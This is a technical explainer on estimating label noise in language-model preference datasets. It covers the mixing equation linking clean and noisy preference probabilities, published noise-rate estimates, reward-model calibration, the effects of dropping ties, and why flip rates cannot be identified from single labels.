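# Estimating Label Noise in Preference Datasets Without Clean Labels

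## What is the noisy label probability, and how does it differ from the true preference?

Developers use preference datasets to train language models to give answers people prefer. Each entry holds a prompt, two candidate responses and a label showing which response a rater chose. The rater may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another language model. Some labels are wrong because the rater misread a response, hit the wrong button or stopped paying attention, and researchers call these errors label noise. Standard training methods treat every label as correct, so it would help to know how many are wrong, and which ones. Few preference datasets include verified labels, however, so researchers usually have to estimate the noise from the noisy labels themselves.

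### Preference pairs, rewards and DPO

A preference pair z = (x, y_a, y_b) consists of a prompt x and two responses in a fixed order. The observed label Ỹ is 0 if the dataset records y_a as the winner and 1 if it records y_b. The order must not depend on which response won. Datasets usually store the winner first, so keeping that order would make every label 0. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest hashing the responses to fix the order.

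Most training methods are based on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), which measures how good the response is, and sets the probability that y_a beats y_b to σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Preferences in this model are therefore probabilistic even without labeling errors.

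In reward modelling, developers train a network to output r by minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the dataset. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward responses while keeping it close to a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward network. They showed that the language model π which solves this reinforcement learning problem already fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between two responses. Their method, DPO, therefore replaces the reward difference with

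u(z) = β [ log(π(y_a | x) / π_ref(y_a | x)) − log(π(y_b | x) / π_ref(y_b | x)) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model produces y given x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. The margin u(z) is the implicit reward difference. The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, so what follows about u(z) also applies to an ordinary reward difference.

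### From the clean label to the recorded one

The clean label Y is the label the pair would have without annotation error, again 0 for y_a and 1 for y_b. The clean preference probability is η(z) = P(Y = 0 | z). It can fall between 0 and 1 because people want different things and one person may waver between two good answers. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), two crowdworkers and two domain experts judge each pair, and they can split three to one without anyone making a mistake. If two responses are equally good and the interface forces a choice, η(z) is 0.5 and neither choice is an error.

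Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, describe the errors with two flip probabilities:

ε0(z) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, z) and ε1(z) = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, z).

The noisy label probability is q(z) = P(Ỹ = 0 | z), the chance that the dataset names y_a as the winner. Such a record can arise in two ways. Either the clean label was 0 and survived, which has probability (1 − ε0(z)) η(z), or the clean label was 1 and flipped, which has probability ε1(z) (1 − η(z)). Adding the two gives the mixing equation:

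q(z) = (1 − ε0(z)) η(z) + ε1(z) (1 − η(z)).

Qu and colleagues define q(z) among the pairs that entered the training set, and they assume that a pair's chance of entering does not depend on its clean label. Under this assumption, η(z) is the same inside the training set as outside it. A team that discards every record whose label conflicts with its own reward model's ranking probably breaks the assumption.

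To see what the noise does to training, fix one pair and average the DPO loss over its clean label:

−η(z) log σ(u) − (1 − η(z)) log σ(−u).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − η(z). It is negative when σ(u) is less than η(z) and positive when it is greater, so the loss has a single minimum where σ(u) = η(z). Solving for u gives u = log(η(z) / (1 − η(z))), the log-odds of η(z), written logit η(z). If we average over the observed label instead, q(z) replaces η(z) and the minimum is at logit q(z).

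Suppose a pair has a true preference probability of η = 0.9, and either clean label flips with probability ε = 0.2. The noisy label probability is then q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. DPO's target margin is logit 0.9 = 2.20 with clean labels and logit 0.74 = 1.05 with noisy ones. The odds in favour of y_a fall from nine to one to a little under three to one. The noise can't be detected from q alone, because a clean pair with η = 0.74 would produce the same distribution of labels.

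When both flip probabilities equal ε, the mixing equation simplifies to q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). This noise pulls every preference towards ½ but never reverses one as long as ε is below ½. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the same result as a gap of 2ε|η − ½| between the clean and noisy optimum, which is 0.16 in the example. The effect is less even on the margin scale, where strong preferences, arguably the ones a developer most wants the model to learn, lose the most. At ε = 0.2, a pair with η = 0.6 goes from a margin of 0.41 to 0.24, while one with η = 0.99 drops from 4.60 to 1.35. Even a unanimous preference has a margin of only logit 0.8 = 1.39 at this noise level.

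All of this describes an ideal model that can set u(z) freely for each pair and is trained on the full distribution of that pair's labels. A real network shares parameters across pairs and is typically trained on one label per pair, so its margins are close to logit q(z) only if it generalises well and doesn't memorise the labels.

### Uniform, label-dependent and pair-dependent noise

The simplest assumption is that every label in the dataset has the same probability ε of being flipped. Suppose an annotator clicks at random on 40% of the comparisons, regardless of their content, and judges the rest correctly. Half of the random clicks still land on the right response, so the flip rate is 0.2, as in the example above. Much of the work on robust training assumes this kind of noise, mainly because it leaves only one unknown.

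With label-dependent noise, ε0 and ε1 differ but stay the same from pair to pair. Position bias can cause this kind of noise. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a test in which language models compared two similar answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%, and in 75.0% it favoured whichever answer came first. These are old models and the test was deliberately hard, but the same bias can affect preference labels. Suppose y_a always appears first, and a judge flips a clean label favouring y_a with probability 0.05 and one favouring y_b with probability 0.35. A pair with η = 0.4, where people mildly prefer y_b, then gets q = 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.59. The learned margin now has the wrong sign, which cannot happen when both labels flip at the same rate below one half.

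Liang and colleagues argue that the distinction doesn't matter for preference data, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. Their argument holds if the display order is random and the names y_a and y_b don't depend on it. The response preferred by the clean label is then in the favoured position half the time, so both flip probabilities average 0.20, and the pair with η = 0.4 gets q = 0.44, which is back on the correct side of 0.5. The argument fails when the bias comes from a feature of the response itself, because that feature stays with the response when the order changes.

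Length is an example. In the same tests of language-model judges, the experimenters padded 23 answers containing a numbered list with a rephrased copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This error occurs only in pairs where one response is padded, so the flip probabilities depend on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the realistic case for human raters too. Comparing two long, dense answers tires readers, so they make more errors than when comparing two short ones. Xu and colleagues let the flip probability vary with response length, how hard the text is to predict, and the reward margin, but they still use the same probability whichever clean label the pair has.

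### How noisy are preference datasets?

Papers on robust training often open by saying that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues, for example, cite seven works for this range, but it goes back to a single compilation. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), one of the seven, gives the range in its abstract and supports it with a table that includes the other six.

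Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as the verdict of a domain expert. They list a noise rate of 19 to 37% for human raters, which they attribute to crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat assistants. But the MT-Bench raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the original paper classes as experts. On first-turn answers, two raters agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner and 63% of the time when ties counted as votes, which gives disagreement rates of 19% and 37%. The 15 to 34% listed for AI judges on the same benchmark likewise matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters, since the two agreed 85% and 66% of the time. The 22% listed for summarisation corresponds to an AI labeller that matched human choices 78.0% of the time in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023).

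These entries measure disagreement between raters, which can be very different from the error rate. Nobody compared the votes with a correct answer. Two raters who label a pair independently, each choosing y_a with probability q, disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If η = 0.9 and neither rater makes errors, they disagree 18% of the time, which is close to the lower MT-Bench figure of 19%. If instead every pair had one right answer and all pairs had the same error rate, 19% disagreement would mean that about 11% of labels are wrong. The 37% figure is harder to interpret because it counts a vote for y_a and a vote for a tie as a disagreement, and binary labels don't allow ties.

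Other agreement rates fall in a similar range. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, who were not screened for agreement. Some of the disagreement is about what the question means. While building its safety dataset, the *BeaverTails* (2023) team found that its criteria for a harmless answer were too simple, revised them and discussed hard cases with the annotators almost daily. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% in two months, so it seems unlikely that carelessness alone caused the earlier disagreement.

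Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more recent attempt at a direct count in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, which draws on Reddit votes. No one checked the flagged samples by hand, so these percentages count suspected errors. When nearly half of a dataset is flagged, the cause may be a model that predicts the labels poorly as much as labels that are wrong. The spread suggests that a single range of noise rates for all preference data isn't very useful.

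Label error can be measured when a true reward exists. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that 60% and 55% of the labels in two datasets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand contradict the programmed reward. Choosing at random would contradict it about 50% of the time. The higher rates suggest that the raters were judging something other than what the reward function scores, so it is unclear whether the contradicting labels are errors, even though the reward is known.

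### What flipped labels do to a trained model

Gao and colleagues also ran the experiment that made the problem widely known. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of new responses, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on them with DPO. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the model before DPO. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Later papers, including *ROPO* and *When Human Preferences Flip*, repeat the larger figure without mentioning that it applies only at high noise rates. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more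 than half the time, which fits the mixing equation, since uniform noise below 50% weakens preferences without reversing them.

For one of its three kinds of noise, that experiment draws each label from a Bradley-Terry model over the reward scores, with an adjustable temperature, and counts every win for the lower-scored response as noise. This is odd under the definitions above, because at a temperature of 1 the labels follow η(z) and contain no annotation error.

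Newer results also show that label noise hurts performance, though the loss can be much smaller. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10 to 30% of the labels flipped and report that the quality of DPO falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. Liang and colleagues report that plain DPO fell only from 90.60% to 82.67% for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback when they flipped 40% of the labels. However, their data already contained some errors before they added artificial flips. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already flipped, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the share to 32%, because some of the new flips correct existing errors. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) derive guarantees for a limited number of training steps that weaken as noise grows, and they treat mislabelling and genuine uncertainty as separate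 noise models.

### Why clean labels are usually missing

One reason to estimate label noise without a clean subset is the cost of creating one. It takes extra annotation, model review or manual cleaning, which Qu and colleagues describe as expensive and sometimes infeasible. The *BeaverTails* team required 90% agreement on inspected batches and judged that requiring 100% would be neither realistic nor commercially viable for the firm supplying the labels.

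Spending more money wouldn't settle the matter, though, because preference data depend on subjective evaluation, as Pan and colleagues point out, whereas a label on a cat photograph can usually be checked against the photograph. Experts disagree too. In the earlier summarisation work that the 2022 instruction-following paper cites, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a second opinion would also vary with the expert who gave it.

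A stable clean label may not always exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings, where one annotator scored two prompts with very similar meanings. The two scores differed by at least 15 points often enough for the paper to conclude that a nontrivial share of the ratings may not express a settled preference. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since the prompts were not identical. But when a rater has no settled view, the clean label Y depends on a convention about whose judgement counts, under which instructions, and after how much thought. A dataset that stores one click per pair seldom records any of this.

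## How is q(z) estimated from the observed labels?

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a single label provides very little information about q(z). A model can still learn q(z) by pooling many similar pairs. Training doesn't require clean labels, because some loss functions are smallest on average when the prediction equals the probability of the recorded label.

Suppose a model predicts a probability p that the dataset names y_a as the winner. The log loss is −log p if the recorded label is 0 and −log(1 − p) if it is 1. The DPO loss is the log loss with p = σ(u), so the earlier result applies here too, and the log loss averaged over a pair's observed label is smallest at p = q(z). Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score, another such rule, is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if y_a won and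 0 otherwise. Its average is (p − q(z))² + q(z)(1 − q(z)), and only the first term depends on p. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging with Confidence* that both rules recover the preference probability from single binary labels, even when a language model writes its prediction as text and receives the score as a reward.

This calculation does not use the clean label. In the earlier example, η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2 gave q = 0.74. A model that predicts 0.74 has an average log loss of 0.57 on the noisy labels, while one that predicts the true preference of 0.9 has a loss of 0.68. A developer who picks the model with the lower loss on noisy held-out labels will therefore pick the one that estimates q. For the same reason, an ordinary reward model fitted to noisy labels estimates q rather than η.

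Researchers who study noisy labels in image classification often start with this step. In *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) fit the noisy label probabilities with an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression or a neural network. They must also assume an upper bound on the noise rate before they can infer anything about the clean classes.

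### Reward models and DPO margins

A reward model gives the estimate q̂(z) = σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)), but this Bradley-Terry form can be too rigid for noisy labels even when it fits the clean preferences exactly. For example, if one response beats a second with η = 0.9 and the second beats a third with η = 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the first beats the third with η = 0.988. With a flip rate of 0.2, the three noisy probabilities are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.79. A reward model that fits the first two probabilities predicts 0.89 for the third, because its reward differences have to add up. A classifier that reads both responses together doesn't have this restriction, though its probabilities for the two orderings of a pair should sum to 1.

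After DPO training, the estimate of q(z) is σ(u(z)). Qu and colleagues treat σ(u(z)) and 1 − σ(u(z)) as the model's predicted preference distribution. The β in u(z) should be the one used in training, since a different value rescales every margin. The language model usually starts out identical to the reference model, so u(z) is initially 0 and every estimate is 0.5. Stopping training too soon leaves the estimates near 0.5, and continuing too long lets the model fit individual labels.

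Early stopping is the usual compromise. The developer sets aside some noisy labels, computes the log loss on them during training and keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss. Accuracy is a poor substitute for log loss because it depends only on whether each prediction is above or below one half.

The developer can estimate q(z) for every pair by cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until every part has been predicted. Each q̂(z) then comes from a model that wasn't trained on that pair's label. Both orderings of a pair must stay in the same part, and it's safer to keep records from the same user or prompt together as well. Early stopping needs its own held-out labels, separate from the part being predicted.

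Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the data, splitting by user, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from 5. This design also serves as cross-fitting, because the average prediction from the 5 models not trained on a pair is a held-out estimate of the probability of its recorded label. They warn that five predictions per pair may leave the estimate with a large variance.

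### Memorisation of single labels

This estimation fails mainly when a large model memorises the labels. If a pair has one label and the label is 0, its training loss is −log σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows, so no finite u minimises it. A network with enough capacity to treat each pair separately can push its estimate towards 1 for every pair recorded as 0, and towards 0 for every pair recorded as 1.

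For 1,000 pairs with q = 0.74, a model that memorises the labels will predict nearly 1 for about 740 pairs and nearly 0 for about 260, with a training loss close to zero. A model that correctly predicts 0.74 for every pair has a training loss of about 0.57. The worse estimate therefore has the lower training loss, and the memorising model is as confident in the flipped labels as in the correct ones.

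Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much this happens in reward models built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For each pair, they took the probability the model gave the recorded winner when the pair was in the training data and subtracted the probability when it was not. They did this for 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from a second dataset of user conversations. For most pairs, the probability was higher when the model had trained on the pair, but large differences were rare because models that had not trained on the pair already favoured the recorded winner in most cases.

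Their analysis of which pairs had large gaps is more useful for estimating q. In PRISM, these were often pairs where the user chose a very short answer. The reward models had learned that longer answers tend to win, applied this too broadly to unseen pairs, and memorised the exceptions. Held-out estimates avoid this memorisation but keep the length bias, so q̂(z) may be too low for a short answer that raters would reliably choose. The size of the user's stated preference also predicted how well the models fitted a pair in training, but was much less predictive of how well they did on the pair when it was held out. High confidence on a training pair is therefore weak evidence that q(z) is close to 0 or 1.

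Developers of large systems have run into the same problem. *Command A* (2025), the report on Cohere's language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. The team trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then moved to about 350,000 better ones. They also replaced hard labels with soft targets, such as 0.999 for trusted comparisons and 0.5 for trusted ties. With a target of 0.999, the best margin is a finite 6.9, so the margin doesn't grow without limit. But this also changes what the model estimates, because 0.999 reflects the developers' confidence in a label rather than a frequency in the data. In the first stage, an ensemble of reward models had also relabelled the pairs, so the model learned the ensemble's labels.

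### Several labels for the same pair

If n raters label the same pair independently, the share who choose y_a estimates q(z) without any model. This estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). At q = 0.74, the standard error is 0.22 with 4 labels and 0.09 with 25, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 77 labels. With 4 labels, all the raters agree about 30% of the time, which makes the pair look certain when it isn't. Substituting the observed share for q in the formula makes this worse, since a unanimous vote then gives an estimated standard error of zero.

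The raters must also come from the pool that labelled the dataset. If 25 experts label a pair that one crowdworker originally labelled, the result estimates q(z) for experts, not for crowdworkers. Repeated labels can also give some information about how reliable individual annotators are.

A team with a fixed labeling budget has to choose between many labels on a few pairs and one label on many pairs. Li and colleagues compared 5,000 prompts with ten labels each against 50,000 prompts with one label each, measuring mean squared error against ten-vote averages on 1,000 other prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, the error was 0.097 with repeated labels and 0.076 with single labels and a Brier reward. Li and colleagues conclude that single labels use the budget better. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the training method also differed. They used supervised fine-tuning for the repeated labels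 and reinforcement learning for the single ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, single labels with a log-loss reward gave a slightly higher error (0.119) than repeated labels (0.114).

### Language-model judges

We can estimate a language-model judge's q(z) by having it label the same pair repeatedly or, for many models, by reading the probability of each possible verdict. This is the q(z) we want if the same judge labelled the dataset with the same prompt and sampling settings. The settings matter because a judge that always outputs its most likely verdict has a q(z) of 0 or 1 for a given order of the responses, even if its token probabilities are almost evenly split. If the judge reasons before answering, the probability of its verdict depends on the reasoning it wrote, so that probability has to be averaged over several attempts.

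If people labelled the dataset, drawing more verdicts from a judge doesn't help much. Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B against votes from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering as randomly chosen personas. The mean squared error was 0.116 with token probabilities, 0.125 with 10 sampled verdicts and 0.122 with 30. If the samples are independent, the small improvement from 10 to 30 implies that sampling error accounted for only about 0.005 of the 0.125. Most of the rest came from the difference between the judge's preferences and the target's, which averaging more verdicts can't remove. Because the target votes came from a model, these errors don't measure how far the judge is from human raters.

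Response order is another source of error. When Li and colleagues swapped the two responses, a given response's chance of winning, as estimated from Qwen-2.5-7B's token probabilities, changed by 0.34 on average. If the original raters saw the responses in random order, the estimate should average over both orders.

Asking a judge to state a distribution over labels may work better than sampling labels from the judge. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares the two methods across 120 settings and finds that stated distributions match human annotations better, while sampling predicts the majority label better. Neither method is a safe replacement for human votes. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement across several tasks.

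A judge becomes more useful when some human labels are available. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the gap between a judge's scores for two responses by a constant fitted to human choices, then applies the sigmoid. This amounts to a small classifier that estimates the human q from the judge's score gap.

### Calibration curves and temperature scaling

An estimate is calibrated if, among all pairs with a prediction of p, the dataset names y_a as the winner in a fraction p of them. To check this, developers group held-out pairs by predicted probability and plot the observed share of wins against the average prediction in each group. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the plot as

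Σ_m (n_m / n) |f_m − p̄_m|,

where group m has n_m of the n predictions, an observed share f_m and an average prediction p̄_m. If a group of 200 pairs has an average prediction of 0.9 and 148 recorded wins for y_a, its gap is |0.74 − 0.9| = 0.16.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, includes every test pair in both orders with opposite labels. Otherwise, in datasets that store the winner first, the observed share would be 1 in every group. Including both orders also gives a model that always predicts 0.5 a calibration error of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned errors are zero for any model that always predicts the average. The log loss or Brier score should therefore be reported too, since both get worse when the model fails to tell pairs apart.

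Even a model that distinguishes between pairs can be calibrated on average and wrong for each pair. If half the pairs in a group have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.58, a prediction of 0.74 for all of them passes the calibration test. Because Verhoeven and colleagues found a length bias, it would make sense to draw separate calibration curves for pairs where y_a is the longer response and pairs where it is the shorter.

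The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which replaces σ(u) with σ(u/T), where T is the single number that minimises the log loss on held-out labels. If a model gives a margin of 2.2 to pairs that y_a wins 74% of the time, T = 2.1 lowers its prediction from 0.9 to 0.74. The preferred response stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For the Gemma judge above, temperature scaling cut the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.084 and the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083.

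When the held-out labels are noisy, all of these checks test only q. A model that predicted η perfectly would look overconfident, with predictions of 0.9 where the dataset shows 0.74, and temperature scaling would move it towards q and away from η. Calibration is therefore of limited use to methods that need η, and checking an estimate of the noise requires other evidence. For example, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that its method recovers annotator reliability if the preference model matches the clean preferences exactly, but a good calibration curve on noisy labels can't confirm that condition.

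### How well calibrated are current reward models?

Recent measurements vary widely, partly because they test different things. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The calibration error was below 0.1 for all four methods. The smaller models mostly predicted values near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. *RewardUQ* also chose training settings that kept the error to at most 0.05 on 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. That is closer to a test of q, because those labels come from the same source as the training labels.

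*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench for three models with 32 billion parameters: 26.7% for a Qwen-2.5 baseline, 10.6% for a model trained to predict a distribution over quality ratings, and 5.2% for a further-tuned version of that model. Their accuracies were 70%, 81% and 91%, respectively. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% on half of another benchmark, RM-Bench Normal, after fitting a scale and an offset on the other half. This shows that the score margins carry usable information about confidence, but not that the model would be calibrated on new data without the adjustment.

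Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so accuracy is only a rough guide to calibration. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

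Almost all of these figures compare predictions with benchmark labels, which come from a different process than the training labels. A model that had learned the training set's q perfectly could therefore still score badly on the benchmark. If the training labels had a flip rate of 0.2 and the benchmark had no errors, the model would predict 0.74 for pairs that y_a wins 90% of the time and look underconfident. The relevant measure for estimating q is the error on held-out labels from the same dataset, which papers seldom report.

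### Selection into the dataset

Held-out labels can only test the estimate on pairs that entered the dataset. Connecting q(z) with people's preferences in general takes the earlier assumption that a pair's chance of entering doesn't depend on its clean label, which Qu and colleagues call label-independent sampling. Write S for the event that the record enters, which must have a positive probability. Bayes' rule gives

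P(Y = 0 | z, S) = P(S | Y = 0, z) η(z) / [P(S | Y = 0, z) η(z) + P(S | Y = 1, z) (1 − η(z))].

Under the assumption, P(S | Y = 0, z) and P(S | Y = 1, z) are equal and cancel, leaving η(z). If they differ, selection multiplies the odds in favour of y_a by their ratio. The mixing equation still holds for the selected records, but with a different η(z). A filter that acts on the recorded label can also change the flip probabilities.

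Dropping ties, a common filter, can break the assumption. Suppose raters make no errors and would choose y_a 75% of the time if they had to pick. They may also declare a tie, and do so whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold. This is the Rao-Kupper model, one of two classical tie models covered in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). With a moderate threshold (ν = 2 in the model's notation), y_a wins 60% of the time, y_b wins 14%, and 26% are ties.

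With ties removed, y_a wins 0.60 / 0.743 = 81% of the remaining records. A record is kept with probability 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 if the clean label favours y_a, but only 0.143 / 0.25 = 0.57 if it favours y_b. A perfect estimate of q from this dataset would therefore be 0.81, which overstates the forced-choice preference of 0.75 even though no label is wrong.

Under the second classical model, due to Davidson, dropping ties is instead harmless, provided that the tied raters would have split in the same ratio as the other raters if forced to choose. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to e^((r_a + r_b)/2) and the probabilities of a win are proportional to e^(r_a) and e^(r_b), where r_a and r_b are the two rewards. Dropping ties therefore leaves the ratio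 of wins at e^(r_a − r_b), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. A dataset whose ties have been dropped can't show which model is closer to the truth.

Keeping the ties can also skew the estimate. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes either counting each tie as both a win and a loss or dropping it in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. If each tie in the Rao-Kupper example counts as half a win for each side, y_a gets 73% of the wins, a little below the 75% it gets under forced choice. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that a preference model without ties misjudges the strength of preferences, although its experiments had no human-labelled data with ties.

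Removing low-margin pairs can have the same effect. If raters report how strongly they prefer the winner and the team drops every weak preference, the arithmetic is the same as in the Rao-Kupper example. A filter based only on the prompt and responses is safer because it doesn't depend on the clean label, but it leaves no data on the kinds of pairs it removes. A filter based on reward-model margins can depend on the labels or only on the prompt and responses. If the model was trained on the labels it is filtering, it may have memorised them, and its margin then depends on the recorded label as well as the pair. Cross-fitted margins largely avoid this.

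## Why does q(z) alone not reveal the noise?

Even if a developer knew q(z) exactly for every pair, the mixing equation would have one known number and three unknowns per pair: η(z), ε0(z) and ε1(z). Assuming symmetric noise still leaves two unknowns. Very different combinations of preference and noise therefore fit the same labels equally well.

### Identifiability and a counterexample

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would pin it down. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give the standard definition. Let θ stand for a model's unknown parameters and P_θ for the distribution of observed data they produce. The parameters are identifiable if

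P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′,

so that two different sets of parameters never produce the same distribution. For a preference pair with one recorded label, θ consists of η, ε0 and ε1, while P_θ consists only of the probability q of seeing label 0 and the probability 1 − q of seeing label 1.

The example with q = 0.74 shows that the condition fails even for symmetric noise. Every row below gives q = 0.74:

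| Clean preference η | Flip rate ε | Clean margin, logit η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 1.05 | Preferences vary and every label is correct |
| 0.82 | 0.125 | 1.52 | Preferences vary and some labels are wrong |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.20 | Preferences vary less and more labels are wrong |
| 1 | 0.26 | infinite | Preferences are unanimous and all variation is error |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.20 | Most people prefer y_b and most labels are wrong |

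A developer would want to train differently in each case. In the first row, DPO's target margin of 1.05 is already right, and correcting for noise would exaggerate the preference. In the fourth, the margin should be as large as training allows. But if 740 of 1,000 such labels are for y_a, that result is equally probable under every row, so no statistical test on the labels can distinguish the rows. More labels would make the estimate of q more precise but would not help identify the right row.

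The second row illustrates an argument from Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*. If noise acts in two stages, the first stage can be counted as part of the preference rather than as noise. Suppose raters misread the responses and prefer the wrong one 10% of the time, then click the wrong button 12.5% of the time. Together the two stages flip 20% of labels. If the clean label means the choice a rater would make after reading carefully, η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. If it means the choice the rater intended to click, η = 0.82 and ε = 0.125. Some of the ambiguity is therefore about what counts as an error.

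### The mirror solution

The last row of the table is the third row with the clean label swapped. Under symmetric noise, replacing η with 1 − η and ε with 1 − ε never changes q. With two noise rates, replacing (η, ε0, ε1) with (1 − η, 1 − ε1, 1 − ε0) also leaves q unchanged.

Researchers usually rule out the mirror solution by assuming that ε0 + ε1 is below 1, which for symmetric noise means that ε is below ½. The mirror's rates add to 2 − (ε0 + ε1), so only one of the two solutions can satisfy the assumption. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) makes this assumption for each example separately. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) interprets it to mean that noisy labels agree with clean ones on average. If the sum is exactly 1, q equals ε1 whatever η is,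 and the labels contain no information about the preference.

The assumption is reasonable for most raters on most pairs, but it can fail on some kinds of pair. In the test with padded lists described earlier, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time. If the clean label always favours the shorter answer, the flip rate on these pairs is 0.913. An analyst who had only GPT-3.5's labels and assumed symmetric noise below ½ would conclude that padding improves an answer. The experimenters could recognise the error because they had added the padding themselves.

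### Why more pairs do not help

If the flip probability can vary freely, a larger dataset does not reveal the noise, because each new pair adds its own unknowns along with another value of q(z). Under symmetric noise, for any ε(z) between 0 and the smaller of q(z) and 1 − q(z), some η(z) reproduces q(z) exactly. This includes ε(z) = 0 everywhere, so no set of single labels can rule out an error-free dataset. If ε(z) is instead at its upper limit everywhere, every clean preference is unanimous and every minority label is a mistake.

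A neural network with one output for η(z) and another for ε(z) has the same problem. If the network is flexible enough, many splits between the two outputs reach the same lowest loss on the noisy labels. The split it learns then depends on its starting weights, its architecture and any penalties the developer added. The estimated flip probabilities may look plausible and still reflect those choices more than the data.

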